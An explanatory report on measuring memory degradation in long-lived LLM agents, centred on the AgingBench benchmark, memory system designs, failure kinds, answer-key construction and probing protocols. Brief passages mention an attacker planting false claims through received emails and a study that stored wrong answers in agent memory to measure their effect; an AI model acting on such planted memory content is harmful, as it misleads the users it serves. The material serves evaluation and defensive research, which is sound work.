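# How to measure memory degradation in long-lived LLM agents

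## How an agent's memory works and how it goes wrong

An LLM agent is a program that uses a large language model to carry out tasks such as answering questions, drafting emails or editing code. Many agents now work with the same person for weeks or months, in separate conversations or work periods called sessions. The model itself keeps nothing between sessions, so the agent relies on a memory system, which is software that writes information down, stores it and finds it again later. Memory degradation is a decline in how much the agent gets right about its own past as sessions accumulate. It can happen even when the model and its instructions haven't changed.

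*Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) calls this decline "aging" and introduces AgingBench, a benchmark that tracks it over histories of 50 to 200 sessions.

### Why frozen weights are not enough

A language model computes an answer from two things: its weights and the text in front of it. Freezing the weights fixes the function but not the input. For a long-lived agent the input depends on the store, meaning the saved contents of the memory at a given moment. Zhu and colleagues write the update after each session as

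$$M_{t+1} = U(M_t, H_t; \theta)$$

Here $M_t$ is the store before session $t$, $H_t$ is the dialogue of that session, and $U$ is the memory system's write function. The parameters $\theta$ cover the language model that writes the memory, its prompts and any word limit. Even if $\theta$ never changes, $M$ changes every session, so the answering model receives different material with the same question at session 8 and at session 50.

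This happens without any retraining, so it differs from catastrophic forgetting, in which further training erodes what a network learned earlier. Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, likewise distinguish damage to weights from competition among items in a prompt.

An agent can sometimes work without a memory system if its whole history is in the prompt, and a model in that position (the full-context baseline) makes a useful comparison. But context windows have a hard limit, and Hu, Wang and McAuley (2026), in *Evaluating Memory in LLM Agents via Incremental Multi-Turn Interactions*, point out that an agent past that limit must discard its earliest text. They describe memory as a compressed record that the agent builds piece by piece. The system chooses what to keep before anyone has asked the question that depends on it, a problem that Zhu and colleagues call the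 write-before-query barrier.

### One fact, four steps

In one AgingBench history, a user who wants to reserve a library study room mentions their membership number, 46912, in passing. Much later, the user asks, "Can you remind me of the number for my library account?" For the agent to answer correctly, four things have to go right between those two messages.

The first step is writing, in which the memory system turns the dialogue into whatever it will keep, either after the session or after each exchange. In most systems, a language model called the internal model does this. The user was asking about a room, and the number was incidental. A note that the user reserved a study room would be accurate but would omit the number, the one detail that matters later.

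After the record is stored, later writes add to the store, and in some systems they merge or overwrite existing records. The user mentions an uncle's library number, 98723, in session 14 and cousin Alex's, 55834, in session 61. By session 196, the history contains twelve library numbers that belong to other people.

Retrieval selects which parts of the memory to show the model for the current question. The user now says "library account", but the original sentence used "membership number", so the search has to match the two phrases. It also has to rank the sentence with the user's own number above a dozen that look almost the same. Some systems skip retrieval and put the entire memory in the prompt.

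The last step is use, in which a model called the reader answers from what the memory supplies. If the memory supplies both the uncle's number and the user's, the reader must work out whose is whose. In most AgingBench runs, the reader is the same model as the internal model.

An error at any of the four steps can produce the same wrong answer, so an engineer cannot tell from the answer alone which step to repair. AgingBench therefore also includes runs that replace a step with an ideal version and check whether the answer becomes correct.

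### The main kinds of memory system

Researchers label memory systems inconsistently. Hu and colleagues classify Mem0, a widely used memory product, as retrieval-augmented generation, while Zhu and colleagues classify it as "agentic memory", and the two groups use "agentic" in different senses. It is safer to classify systems by what the store contains and how its contents reach the reader. Four of the systems in AgingBench cover the main types.

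Naive RAG (retrieval-augmented generation) stores each round of conversation, one user message with its reply, word for word. It also stores an embedding of each round, a list of numbers that places texts of similar meaning near each other. When a question arrives, the reader writes a search query and gets back the rounds whose embeddings are closest to it. The reader may search up to five times. No model ever rewrites the stored rounds, so the sentence with 46912 in it stays in the store indefinitely. A correct answer then depends on the search finding that sentence and the reader using it properly.

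Summarize keeps a single summary and rewrites it after every session. The internal model receives the old summary and the new conversation and writes a new summary, all of which goes into the reader's prompt. The summary is limited to two percent of the words in the history so far, with a minimum limit of 50 words and a maximum of 4,000. Two percent of fifty sessions is one session's worth of text. The model is instructed to keep every name, number and update verbatim while staying under the limit, and eventually it can't do both. If the summary is more than a tenth over the limit, the model gets one more try, and then the program cuts the text to length. The library number has to survive nearly fifty rewrites to still be in the summary at session 50. A variant, Consolidating, keeps the latest session verbatim and summarizes the older ones.

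Self-managed memory is a notebook that the model edits. After each session, the model receives its numbered notes and the day's conversation, and returns a list of operations that add, update or delete notes. A note might read "User's library membership number: 46912". Untouched notes stay as they are, so old facts aren't rewritten every time, but a single mistaken deletion can remove a fact for good. The model is instructed to record other people's information as theirs, so that a reader can tell the user's membership number from an uncle's. The full notebook goes into the prompt.

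Mem0 stores extracted facts and searches them. Its internal model extracts short statements from each round and uses each one to add, update or delete a stored entry. The library exchange would become a line like "User's library membership number is 46912", with no mention of the study room. Such lines are compact and easy to search, but extraction can leave out context they need. For example, "it integrates with this bank" is a poor memory if no stored line records what "it" was.

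### Three failures, and damage from outside

The simplest failure is losing a fact. For example, a user names the hospital they prefer for treatment, and some months later the agent's summary still mentions the treatment but not the hospital. Zhu and colleagues call this compression. The loss can happen when the agent first writes the memory or in any later rewrite. *Beyond Memory Construction* (2026) describes one cause: a model condensing a long session on several topics in one pass tends to omit facts in the middle or among unrelated material.

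In a revision failure, the agent uses an outdated value. For example, a user who had been avoiding dairy says the restriction is over, but the agent keeps planning dairy-free meals. The user's original statement was true at the time, and nothing in its wording marks it as expired. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026), which introduces the Memora benchmark, calls this memory misuse and argues that tests centred on retrieval overlook it.

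Interference occurs when an agent uses a similar item in place of the right one. In another AgingBench history, the user is loyal to the cosmetics brand VelvetEssence and mentions that a neighbour, Sarah, got hooked on MoonAura. When asked for the user's favourite brand, the agent answers MoonAura. No fact has changed, and VelvetEssence may well still be in the memory store. Either similar entries crowded it out of the search results, or the reader model received both brands and picked the wrong one.

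Classifying a memory failure requires checking the store as well as the reply. Suppose VelvetEssence is no longer in the store and the reader, finding only MoonAura, offers that. The reply looks like interference, but Zhu and colleagues count the missing brand as compression, because they measure interference only on facts whose correct value is still in the store. Their revision measure has no such condition, so an outdated answer counts as outdated whether or not the newer value is still in the store.

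A fourth source of damage is maintenance by the operator. When a company moves its assistant to a newer model, for example, the stored memory carries over unchanged, but a different internal model now rewrites it and may drop lines that the old one had kept through every earlier update. Zhu and colleagues call this maintenance aging. Their term also covers flushing and migrating stored memory, but they test only the change of model. Because a memory that a model keeps rewriting loses facts anyway, they compare each run with an otherwise identical run in which the model doesn't change. Naive RAG is exempt because no language model writes its store.

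Zhu and colleagues attribute the harm from compression and interference to accumulation, and the harm from revision and maintenance to discrete events. These groups overlap somewhat, since each update to an attribute is an event, but after twenty updates a store that keeps everything has also accumulated twenty old values. They also pair each mechanism with the step it mainly affects: compression with writing, interference with retrieving, revision with use, and maintenance with the store. This pairing is best treated as a first guess about where to look for a problem.

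### Where the word "interference" comes from

The term "interference" comes from the psychology of human memory, where it has a broader meaning. *Interference theory*, MacLeod's handbook chapter on the history of the subject, distinguishes two kinds. Retroactive interference occurs when later learning makes earlier learning harder to remember, as in the standing joke about a professor of fish biology who forgot the name of a fish whenever he learned the name of a student. Proactive interference occurs when earlier learning disrupts memory for later learning. *Hypothesized Mechanisms Through Which Exercise May Attenuate Memory Interference* gives the example of a teacher who calls a new student by a former student's name.

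Georg Müller and Alfons Pilzecker demonstrated retroactive interference in 1900. Two groups studied a list of paired nonsense syllables, and the group that then studied a second list remembered the first less well. For decades psychologists treated this as the main cause of forgetting. In 1957, Benton Underwood argued that proactive interference explained much of ordinary forgetting. He collected published studies in which people had learned a final list and been tested on it a day later, and found that the more lists they had learned beforehand, the worse they recalled the final one. He also argued that older experiments had overstated the natural rate of forgetting, perhaps threefold, because their subjects had nearly always learned other lists first. MacLeod credits Charles Osgood with first using the terms "proactive interference" and "retroactive interference", in place of "inhibition",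 in 1946.

Classic experiments of this type keep the cue the same and change the response. *Test delay and change awareness moderate retroactive and proactive memory effects* gives the example of "knee–bone" on the first list and "knee–bend" on the second. In that design, the interference comes from the old value of the same item.

Several papers on language models adopt this usage. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) gives a model a stream of readings, such as a patient's blood pressure (120 at triage, 128 ten minutes later, 125 at discharge), and asks for the latest. The earlier readings count as proactive interference. Chattaraj and Raj use the same kind of stream but also ask for the first value, so the later readings count as retroactive interference. *Controlled Memory Interference in Continual LLM Agents* (Ding, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites Underwood and includes superseded states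 among its competing memories.

All three are faithful to the psychology. For testing an agent, though, the broad sense combines two problems that require different information to solve. An earlier blood pressure reading was once the right answer, so the agent needs to know when it was taken to rule it out. The agent can rule out Sarah's brand, which was never the right answer, by knowing whose brand it is. Zhu and colleagues separate the two problems by noting that interference would remain even if no fact in the history ever changed. This report uses their narrower sense, in which "interference" comes from other items that resemble the target, and treats a person's own old values as part of revision. By that definition, *Unable to Forget* studies revision, despite its subtitle. It also tests only the use step, because the whole stream is in one prompt and no memory system is involved.

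### One test or many

Most memory benchmarks feed in a history, ask questions once and report a score. *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents* (Maharana, Lee and colleagues, 2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations between two invented speakers. The conversations average 600 turns and span up to 32 sessions, according to *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (2026). LoCoMo's questions are single-hop (resting on one statement), multi-hop (joining several), temporal, open-domain or adversarial. *LongMemEval* (2024) tests chat assistants on five abilities: extracting information, reasoning across sessions, reasoning about time, handling updated knowledge, and abstaining when there is no answer. The earlier benchmarks therefore touch on revision, but they don't test the same fact again later. *Hippocampus*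 (2026) says LongMemEval collects its answers after the final session, and *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) adds that its standard version asks one question per history, while LoCoMo asks many per conversation.

An agent that scores 70 percent on a memory test after fifty sessions may have scored 70 percent after eight sessions too, because its memory system never recorded the facts it misses. Or it may have scored 95 percent after eight sessions and declined since. The two cases call for different remedies and different forecasts for session 100, but you can't tell them apart from the session-fifty score alone.

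Repeated testing separates the two cases. The evaluator picks certain sessions as checkpoints, freezes the store at each one, and asks a fixed set of questions, called probes, whose correct answers follow from facts planted in the history. The aging curve plots accuracy on these probes against the number of sessions. The probes must not change the memory, or the test would alter what it measures. MemoryOS, one of the systems in AgingBench, changes its state whenever it retrieves, so Zhu and colleagues run the probes on a copy. Testing a set of unrelated histories of different lengths can't replace the curve, because the facts and questions would change along with the length.

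A few other benchmarks come close. Zhu and colleagues name AMemGym as the nearest because it repeats its questions after every period of interaction. *MemTrace* (Long, Chen and colleagues, 2026) breaks the pooled score down by a fact's age, measured as the number of sessions since the fact appeared.

Repeating the probes also makes the answer key harder to write, because some answers change over time. The library number is 46912 at every checkpoint, but one user in AgingBench keeps changing coworking spaces, so the right answer to "What is my current coworking space?" is ZenCubicle at session 8, WhimsyHaven at session 100 and OrbitHaven at session 200. The evaluator needs a correct answer for each probe at each checkpoint. These answers are hard to get from real conversations, which is the main reason for generating the history instead.

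## Building a long history with answers known in advance

There are two orders in which to build a test history. A designer can write the conversations first, then read them through and note down questions and answers. Or the designer can start from the answers, in three steps:

1. List the facts, with the session in which the user will state each one.
2. Produce conversations that contain those statements.
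3. Work out from the list, without rereading the conversations, the correct answer to each probe at each checkpoint. This is the gold answer.

A test that repeats its probes needs answers known in advance. AgingBench's 50-session histories have about 27 probes each and up to ten checkpoints, so each history can need about 270 gold answers. A program can compute them instantly from a dated list, while a person reading the 50 sessions would have to redo the work at every checkpoint and would make mistakes.

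### How LoCoMo's answer key went wrong

For LoCoMo, Maharana and colleagues first gave each invented speaker a persona and a graph of up to 25 dated life events, and language models wrote the conversations from these. Human annotators then edited nearly 15 percent of the turns and removed or replaced about 19 percent of the images. The event graph served as the answer key for one task, summarizing what had happened to a speaker. But the answers for the question-answering task came from the finished conversations, in their original wording where possible. *Learning to Retrieve Missing Evidence for Long-Term Memory QA* (2026) describes how the generator released with the benchmark also reads each complete conversation before creating questions, answers and supporting turns.

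Penfield Labs (2026), in *We audited LoCoMo*, checked the answer key for 1,540 LoCoMo questions, all but the 446 adversarial ones, and found 99 errors (6.4 percent) serious enough to corrupt a score. One gold answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the speaker says only "this beauty", and the caption of the shared picture reads "a red sports car". The car's model appears only in the search query used to find the picture, and no memory system receives that query. For another question, someone speaking on a Thursday mentions "last Saturday", but the key gives the date of the Sunday. In 24 questions, the key attributes a statement to the wrong speaker.

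A system with perfect memory would score about 93.6 percent against this key. The kinds of error matter as much as their number in a test of memory degradation, because an agent loses points for avoiding interference and outdated values when the key has the wrong speaker or date.

### The fact graph

Zhu and colleagues keep AgingBench's planned facts in a directed acyclic graph, a set of items joined by one-way links that never loop back:

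$$G = (\mathcal{F}, \mathcal{E}, \mathcal{I})$$

$\mathcal{F}$ is the set of facts. Each is a triple of subject, relation and value, such as (user, library membership number, 46912), and each planted round carries the number of the session it belongs to. When a value changes, a link runs from the old version to the new one, and the successive values form a version chain. If versions $v_1, v_2, \ldots$ enter the history in sessions $s_1 < s_2 < \ldots$, the gold answer at checkpoint $c$ is the latest version from before it:

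$$g(c) = v_k, \qquad k = \max\{i : s_i < c\}$$

For example, a user names the coworking space QuirkHub in session 2 and ZenCubicle in session 7. The gold answer at checkpoint 8 is ZenCubicle, because that checkpoint comes after eight sessions, numbered 0 to 7.

$\mathcal{E}$ is the set of dependency links, which connect each probe to every fact its answer requires. Some probes follow a chain of facts. To say where the developer of the user's budget app is based, an agent needs the app's name, the developer's name and the developer's location. Other probes count the members of a set, and their gold answer is the number of members the user has mentioned before the checkpoint.

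$\mathcal{I}$ holds the competing material. For a fact, it contains other people's values for the same attribute, which Zhu and colleagues call rivals, and rounds on the same topic that don't include a value. For a chain, it contains a similar chain about someone else's app, and for a count, it contains items that almost belong to the set being counted.

The graph also helps the evaluator explain wrong answers. If an agent gives 98723 as the user's library number, the evaluator can look it up and find that it belongs to the user's uncle. If the agent answers "QuirkHub" at session 50, the graph shows that this value is outdated. A value that appears nowhere in the graph is more likely a garbled memory or an invention.

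### Turning facts into conversations

In the second step, a model that writes dialogue freely may leave out a planned fact or add an unplanned one. Additions are more dangerous. If the model has the user mention in session 30 that they've moved to a quieter coworking space, the gold answer about where the user works is wrong until the next planned change, and the list of facts doesn't show the error.

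AgingBench avoids the problem by inserting ready-made rounds. Zhu and colleagues used a language model to help write and repair a library of facts, rivals and other content, then froze it. A program that calls no model draws items from this library, assigns each to a session and inserts it between the turns of an ordinary conversation. These base conversations are LongMemEval sessions, rewritten so that the user says nothing about their own affairs that a probe could ask about. The same configuration always produces the same history, byte for byte. The inserted rounds can be abrupt. In one session, a user planning meals on a budget suddenly asks whether the assistant has heard of an app called Fintrac.

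In *Ground Truth First*, Spencer (2026) has a language model write whole chat sessions and emails from a list of the facts each must contain. A second check confirms that every planned fact appears and triggers a rewrite if one is missing. After repeated failures, the text goes into the history with a warning attached. The check doesn't look for invented content, and Spencer reports that a later stage exposed one case of it.

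*From Recall to Forgetting* describes the Memora benchmark's simulator, which records the user's full state before and after every session. Three language models must then agree that each conversation expresses the intended change and no other. People also read a random 5 percent of the conversations for each persona, and a single inconsistency is enough to reject the whole batch. When a model writes the dialogue, it is worth at least checking for both missing and unintended changes.

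### Expiry, rates of change and sources

In AgingBench, a value stays current until the user states a new one, and every planted line comes from the user. Real information often goes out of date without anyone saying so, and some of it comes from other people. Spencer's facts have three extra labels to cover these cases.

A fact can also have a period of validity, the dates between which it is true. This allows questions about temporary states that ended without anyone saying so. The rule for the gold answer must then also cover checkpoints where no value is current and the right answer is that there isn't one.

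Another label records how quickly the fact is likely to change, on a five-step scale from permanent to ephemeral. In Spencer's example, a memory system filed a permanent allergy under the user's current state of health, where a passing cold replaced it. The label lets an evaluator see that a temporary fact overwrote a permanent one, instead of just counting the allergy as another lost fact.

The remaining label records the source, which is either something the user said in chat, an email the user sent or an email the user received. Claims in a received email deserve less trust because someone else wrote it, and an attacker could use one to plant false claims. If an agent treats a claim from a received email as the user's own statement, AgingBench's graph cannot represent that error.

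Spencer uses this design to ask questions as of weeks 3, 6 and 9 of a nine-week history. The memory system that led at week 3 had fallen behind by week 9.

### The 50-session build

The main experiments in AgingBench use histories of 50 sessions, or about 122,000 tokens. This fits in the context window of many current models, so a full-context baseline is possible. Each history, or timeline, contains the planted material below. The last column gives the amounts multiplied out.

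| Planted material | Amount per timeline | Rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the user | 12 | 12 |
| Rivals | 12 per fact | 144 |
| Same-topic rounds with no value | 6 per fact | 72 |
| Revised attributes | 3, with 24 versions each | 72 |
| Never-updated controls | 2 | 2 |
| Three-step chains | 3, each with a look-alike | 30 |
| Counting item | 1, with 6 members, 6 near misses and 24 same-topic rounds | 36 |

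This comes to 368 planted rounds, or about seven per session. Never-updated controls are attributes whose values never change, tested with the same form of question as the revised ones. If an agent fails on the coworking space but still remembers who the nutritionist is, the updates are the likely cause. If it fails on both, the problem is probably more general.

All 12 facts enter the history in the first eight sessions, before the first checkpoint, and their rivals come later. The score at session 8 therefore reflects how well the memory system first recorded the facts. Any drop after that happens because later sessions changed the memory or made the right item harder to find. With ten checkpoints, the probes come at sessions 8, 12, 16, 20 and 25, then every five sessions up to 50.

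In the 50-session build, facts change much more often than in ordinary life. The user's coworking space has 24 versions, so it changes about every other session. Zhu and colleagues describe this as packing the competing content of 200 sessions into 50. Failures appear sooner and testing costs less, but the loss per session is not a forecast for a real user. Their 200-session build has 40 versions, one every five sessions.

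The released set has 116 such timelines across six scenarios, including a researcher's assistant, a record of project decisions and a software planning assistant. No fact or competitor appears in two timelines of the same build. For most models, the main experiments use three timelines per scenario, 18 in all.

### One user's timeline

In the lifestyle scenario, an assistant tracks a user's budgets, diet, preferred stores and weekly schedule. The timeline below shows some of the planted lines, paraphrased, from the 200-session build, which has the same ingredients as the 50-session build except for the 40 versions.

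| Session | What the user mentions | Role in the test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Their budget tracking app is Fintrac | Chain, step 1 |
| 0 | GreenLeaf Grocers was a partner vendor for the Urban Harvest Festival | Count, one of six members |
| 1 | Zenthix develops Fintrac | Chain, step 2 |
| 1 | Their library membership number is 46912 | Fact |
| 2 | Zenthix is in Noveria City | Chain, step 3 |
| 2 | They have switched to the coworking space QuirkHub | Version |
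| 5 | Their nutritionist has recently changed to Zorbina | Never-updated control |
| 7 | They now work from ZenCubicle | Version |
| 14 | Their uncle's library number is 98723 | Rival |
| 15 | How are the festival vendors handling payments? | Same topic, no vendor named |
| 32 | The library is holding a book fair | Same topic, no number |
| 61 | Their cousin Alex's library number is 55834 | Rival |
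| 80 | Sophia's investment tool is WealthMaster | Look-alike chain, step 1 |
| 80 | They considered Organic Eden for the festival but didn't partner with it | Near miss |
| 125 | Finovatech developed WealthMaster | Look-alike chain, step 2 |
| 127 | Sunset Produce was a partner for the Coastal Wellness Expo | Near miss |
| 197 | Finovatech is in Riverton City | Look-alike chain, step 3 |
| 197 | OrbitHaven is their new coworking space | Version |

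Five probes draw on these lines. They cover the user's library number, current coworking space and current nutritionist, the headquarters of the company behind the budget app, and the number of vendors at the festival. Only the gold answer for the coworking space changes between checkpoints. The nutritionist is Zorbina, the headquarters is in Noveria City, and the festival has six vendors.

The user introduces Zorbina as a recent change so that the control sounds just like an update. The only difference from the revised attributes is that no later value replaces it. Each later step of the chain is deliberately split across two messages. The user first asks about Fintrac, then says in a separate message, "I heard they're developed by Zenthix." The second message contains the answer but not the name of the app. A memory system that stores the two messages separately, or extracts a note from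 the second alone, can keep the developer's name but lose track of which app it developed.

The two near misses are Organic Eden, which is linked to the right event but was never a partner, and Sunset Produce, which was a partner for a different event. An agent that counts every vendor it finds will get a number above six.

### Changing one setting at a time

Because a program assembles the history, an engineer can change one ingredient and hold the rest fixed. AgingBench's main settings are these:

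| Setting | What varies |
|---|---|
| Sessions | Length of the history, up to about 240 with the present library |
| Checkpoints | When the evaluator asks the probes |
| Rivals and same-topic rounds | Amount of competing material per fact |
| Versions | Number of values each revised attribute takes (6 to 30 in the released experiments) |
| Chain depth | Number of facts to connect (2 to 8) |
| Members and near misses | Size of the set to count (6 to 40 members) and the number of false candidates |
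| Placement | Whether chains and set members come early or accumulate over the history |

If the history grows from 50 sessions to 200 and each fact keeps its 12 rivals, the rivals become four times sparser. This tests how extra unrelated conversation affects memory. A separate setting scales the competing material with the length to keep its density constant, which tests how memory changes as similar material keeps arriving. That is closer to the situation of a long-lived agent. Adding or removing any checkpoint after the first leaves the history unchanged.

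Each condition in an experiment, such as the one with 6 versions per attribute or the one with 30, is called an arm. Arms should use the same facts wherever possible. If the questions in one arm are about coworking spaces and those in the other are about nutritionists, a difference in scores could reflect question difficulty instead of the number of updates. AgingBench has a setting that makes all arms draw the same items from the library, so the evaluator can compare them probe by probe.

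Sharing facts also makes small differences easier to detect. Suppose each arm has $n$ timelines, scores vary between timelines with standard deviation $\sigma$, and a timeline's scores in the two arms have correlation $\rho$. The standard error of the difference between the arms is

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2(1-\rho)}{n}}$$

In the main experiments, the share of revised attributes for which Naive RAG gave an outdated value had a standard deviation of 0.36 across 18 timelines. If each arm uses unrelated facts, the correlation $\rho$ between arms is near 0 and the standard error of their difference is 0.12, so a difference of 0.15 could easily be chance. If shared facts raised $\rho$ to, for illustration, 0.8, the standard error would fall to about 0.05, and the same difference would be hard to dismiss. Some timelines are clearly harder than others, and pairing removes that variation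 from the comparison.

Sharing is limited because deep chains and large sets use up scarce items in the library. The arms that need those chains or sets therefore have fewer timelines.

### Checking the questions

A dated list guarantees that the gold answer matches the plan, but the conversations may not support that answer, or the question may have more than one reasonable reading. Four kinds of checks address these problems.

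The simplest way to keep a model from answering from prior knowledge is to use invented names. A model can't have learned from its training data that a fictional user's nutritionist is named Zorbina. Spencer cites results from another benchmark, MemGym, in which frontier models could answer 70 to 85 percent of the diagnostic questions from prior knowledge when the entities were real.

The program that builds AgingBench also searches each history for stray copies of the answers. Across 3,131 probes, it found no gold value outside the rounds meant to contain it. It puts items in separate timelines if they could answer each other's probes. While writing the library, Zhu and colleagues fixed subtler faults, such as a "rival" that was actually the user's own value and two attributes that were near-synonyms.

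A third check is whether a strong reader can answer the questions when given the full history. Zhu and colleagues gave gpt-6-sol the whole history up to each checkpoint, and it answered 99.0 percent of the probes correctly, with a low of 98.3 percent in any one scenario. If a memory system does much worse with a reader of similar strength, the questions are probably not the cause.

Finally, Zhu and colleagues had gpt-6-sol check the probe questions. For each one, the model read every round that could affect the answer and judged whether a careful reader would give exactly the gold answer. It flagged 100 of 2,667 probes (3.7 percent) as ambiguous, weakly supported, malformed or wrong. The rate ranged from 2.0 percent in the project-decision scenario to 6.7 percent in the research scenario.

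The model flagged 3.7 percent of the probes but answered only 1 percent incorrectly, so it must have given the expected answer to most of the flagged ones. A strong model can often guess what the designer meant, so a high full-context score is weak evidence that every question is sound. The same model also performed both checks, so any blind spot it has will affect both. Building the history from known answers therefore still leaves some errors, though these are more often unclear questions than misread facts like those in LoCoMo's answer key. Someone building a new test could have a model from another family repeat the audit and drop any question that either model flags.

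Spencer ran a check like the full-context one, giving a model all the conversations and emails. The model answered 215 of 220 questions correctly, and Spencer removed the other five. All five depended on facts that appeared only in something another person had written, such as a relative's email, and the model declined to assert them. The questions may not have been faulty, because such caution also protects an agent from planted claims. An alternative is to keep them as a separate group, with a gold answer that names the source, such as "Saturday, according to your sister".

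### The price of invented histories

Real histories would avoid some of these problems, but they are hard to obtain in a usable form. According to *Twists and Turns* (2026), real dialogues about long-running projects take a long time to accumulate, often contain unpublished or proprietary work, and come with no record of which steps depend on which. The paper instead derives 2,018 questions from the graphs behind 224 synthetic dialogues about such projects.

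Invented users communicate more clearly and consistently than real ones, as Spencer acknowledges. AgingBench's user typically states a fact once, in a clear sentence, and announces each change, whereas real people hint, contradict themselves, and change their minds without saying so. Zhu and colleagues don't claim to reproduce the full range of real behaviour, and how far their results apply to deployed agents is a separate question.

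The designer also chooses how many rivals each fact has and how often values change. These choices affect how far accuracy falls, so the size of a decline is harder to interpret than a comparison between two memory systems on the same timelines. Even for that comparison, 18 timelines give somewhat less evidence than 18 independent results would, because some base conversations recur across timelines, although the planted facts differ.

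## Asking the probes and scoring the answers

With a history and its gold answers ready, the evaluator feeds the sessions to the memory system in order and pauses at each checkpoint. The routine there is short:

1. Let the memory system finish writing every session so far, including any work it does in the background.
2. Save a copy of the store.
3. Ask each probe in a new conversation, with writing turned off.
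4. Record the answer, the material the reader received, and whether the gold answer is in the store.
5. Restore the saved copy if anything changed, and continue with the next session.

### Where to stop and what to ask

The first checkpoint should come just after the last of the user's facts enters the history, as in AgingBench. The closer together the later checkpoints are, the more precisely the evaluator can tell when a loss occurred. In one run by Zhu and colleagues, a self-managed notebook had 24 notes at session 8, 71 at session 20, 5 at session 25 and 126 at session 50. An evaluator who checked only at sessions 8 and 50 would have seen what looked like steady growth and missed the update that deleted almost all the notes. A test that includes a planned event, such as a change of model, needs a checkpoint just before the event and several after it.

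The probes should stay the same at every checkpoint, because a new sample could be easier and hide a decline. AgingBench uses the same eight of the 12 facts in each timeline every time, along with all the probes of other kinds, for a total of about 23 questions per checkpoint. The wording should stay fixed too, since a search for "library account" may find different records from a search for "membership number".

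### Keeping the test out of the memory

In some systems, a search changes the store even when writing is turned off. A system might, for instance, count how often it retrieves each record and rank frequently retrieved records higher. The evaluator should probe a copy of any such system, as with MemoryOS. To find out whether an unfamiliar system requires a copy, the evaluator can compare the store before and after a batch of probes.

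Many deployed agents save every conversation, even those in which the user only asks a question. If the evaluator leaves saving on during the probes, a fact that the user stated once will come up nine more times before the last of ten checkpoints. Correct answers would then act as reminders and hide forgetting, and wrong answers would add false records to the agent's memory.

Li, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Memory Echo in Single-Agent Long-Term Memory*, measured something close to the second case. They took 190 questions and, for each one, stored a wrong answer borrowed from another question. One question asks where Caroline moved from four years ago. The correct answer is Sweden, and the stored one was "abstract art". Each question had three versions of the history:

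- The wrong answer went into the store once.
- It went in once, and six searches followed that wrote nothing.
- It went in once, and each of six searches added another record repeating it.

The researchers then added the correct answer to all three versions and asked the question. Accuracy was 98.4 percent in the first two versions and between 64 and 68 percent in the third, depending on which of four memory systems held the records. After another 30 read-only searches, the wrong records were about as prominent in the results as before.

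Read-only searching therefore did no harm in those four systems, but repeated write-back did. Li and colleagues wrote back a planted claim, not an agent's own answers to probes, so the drop of 30 points or more doesn't show how much damage careless probing would do. It is still a good reason to turn write-back off during probing. If the deployed agent saves conversations like the probes, a separate run with write-back on can measure the effect.

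### Four baselines

A score of 70 percent means little until the evaluator knows what simpler arrangements would score on the same probes.

| Baseline | What the reader receives | What the comparison tests |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | The question alone | Whether the reader can guess the answer or already knows it |
| Full context | The whole history | Whether the reader can answer when nothing is missing, and whether a memory system helps at all |
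| Raw passages with search | Unaltered rounds that a search finds | Whether processing the history works better than saving all of it |
| Recent window | The latest part of the history, at the same reading cost | Whether the memory system selects better than recency alone |

Spencer ran three of the four. The reader with no memory scored 15 to 17 percent, probably because the correct response to some questions is to decline to answer, which such a reader does anyway. On the shorter histories, full context scored 97.9 percent and the best memory system 96.8 percent, so at that length the memory system reduced the amount of text to read but didn't improve accuracy.

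The recent window contained the latest whole events that fit in about 1,800 tokens, the average amount the best memory system gave its reader. It scored 73.0 percent, about 24 points below that system. On the nine-week histories it scored between 43 and 66 percent, but this comparison is slightly unfair because Spencer kept the window at its original size, while the amount the memory system gave its reader had grown by 48 percent by week 9.

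AgingBench uses Naive RAG as its raw-passage baseline. At session 50, gpt-6-luna answered 62 percent of the fact probes correctly with Naive RAG, 87 percent with Self-managed memory, and 2 percent with Consolidating. These results suggest that a model's notes can work better than saving everything, but that rewriting can work far worse.

### One reader for every system

Published scores for memory systems often come from different readers, meaning the model and prompt that generate the answers. Penfield, in *Proposal*, objects that each system uses its own answer prompt. The choice of reader can affect scores more than the choice of memory method. On AgingBench's fact probes at session 50, Naive RAG beat full context by 58 percent to 8 with gpt-4o-mini but lost by 62 percent to 94 with gpt-6-luna. Spencer cites a similar result from the MemDelta study, where the ranking of memory methods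 changed with the family of the answering model.

A fair comparison therefore needs the same reader for every system, with the same model, settings, answer instructions and limit on searches. The result holds only for that reader, so it is worth repeating the comparison with a second one. Zhu and colleagues archive the store at every checkpoint, so a new reader can answer from those archives without anyone rebuilding the memory.

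AgingBench's main runs use the same model as the reader and the internal model, so a stronger model may write better notes, read them better, or both. Giving the archived stores to the new reader also isolates the effect of better reading.

### Labelling each answer

AgingBench asks for a bare name or number, and a program compares the reply with the gold answer. The program ignores capital letters, punctuation and a leading "the", and it allows two extra words, such as a title or a unit. It uses three labels:

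- **Correct:** the reply matches the gold answer. For a count, the number must be exact.
- **Competitor named:** the reply is wrong and gives a competitor from the fact graph. This can be another person's value, another version of a revised attribute, or a count that is too high.
- **Declined:** the reply is "unknown", "not found" or something similar.

Some wrong answers, such as an invented name or a count that is too low, fit none of these three labels and need a fourth, "other".

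Separately, the program checks whether the gold answer is in the store. If the whole memory goes into the prompt, the program searches that text. Otherwise, it scans every stored item. When a question asks for a count, the check passes only if every member of the set is in the store.

One question can receive all three labels over a single history. For example, the user who is loyal to VelvetEssence mentions the brand only once, in session 4. The table shows how the answers to a question about this user's favourite cosmetics brand change over the history, using a self-managed notebook with gpt-4o-mini.

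| Session | Notes | Gold answer in store | Reply | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 24 | Yes | VelvetEssence | Correct |
| 12 to 20 | 44 to 71 | Yes | MoonAura | Competitor named |
| 25 and 30 | 5 and 28 | No | Has no such information | Declined |
| 35 | 57 | No | SparkSilhouette | Competitor named |
| 40 to 50 | 74 to 126 | No | LushLuxe | Competitor named |

Accuracy on this question is zero from session 12 onwards, but the cause changes. The model had recorded VelvetEssence as a preferred store, not a brand, so by session 12 the only note about cosmetics concerned the neighbour's MoonAura. After session 24, the model deleted 86 notes in one update, leaving the reader with no information to answer from. Later sessions mentioned only other people's brands, and the reader answered LushLuxe, based on a new note about a roommate talking the user into trying it.

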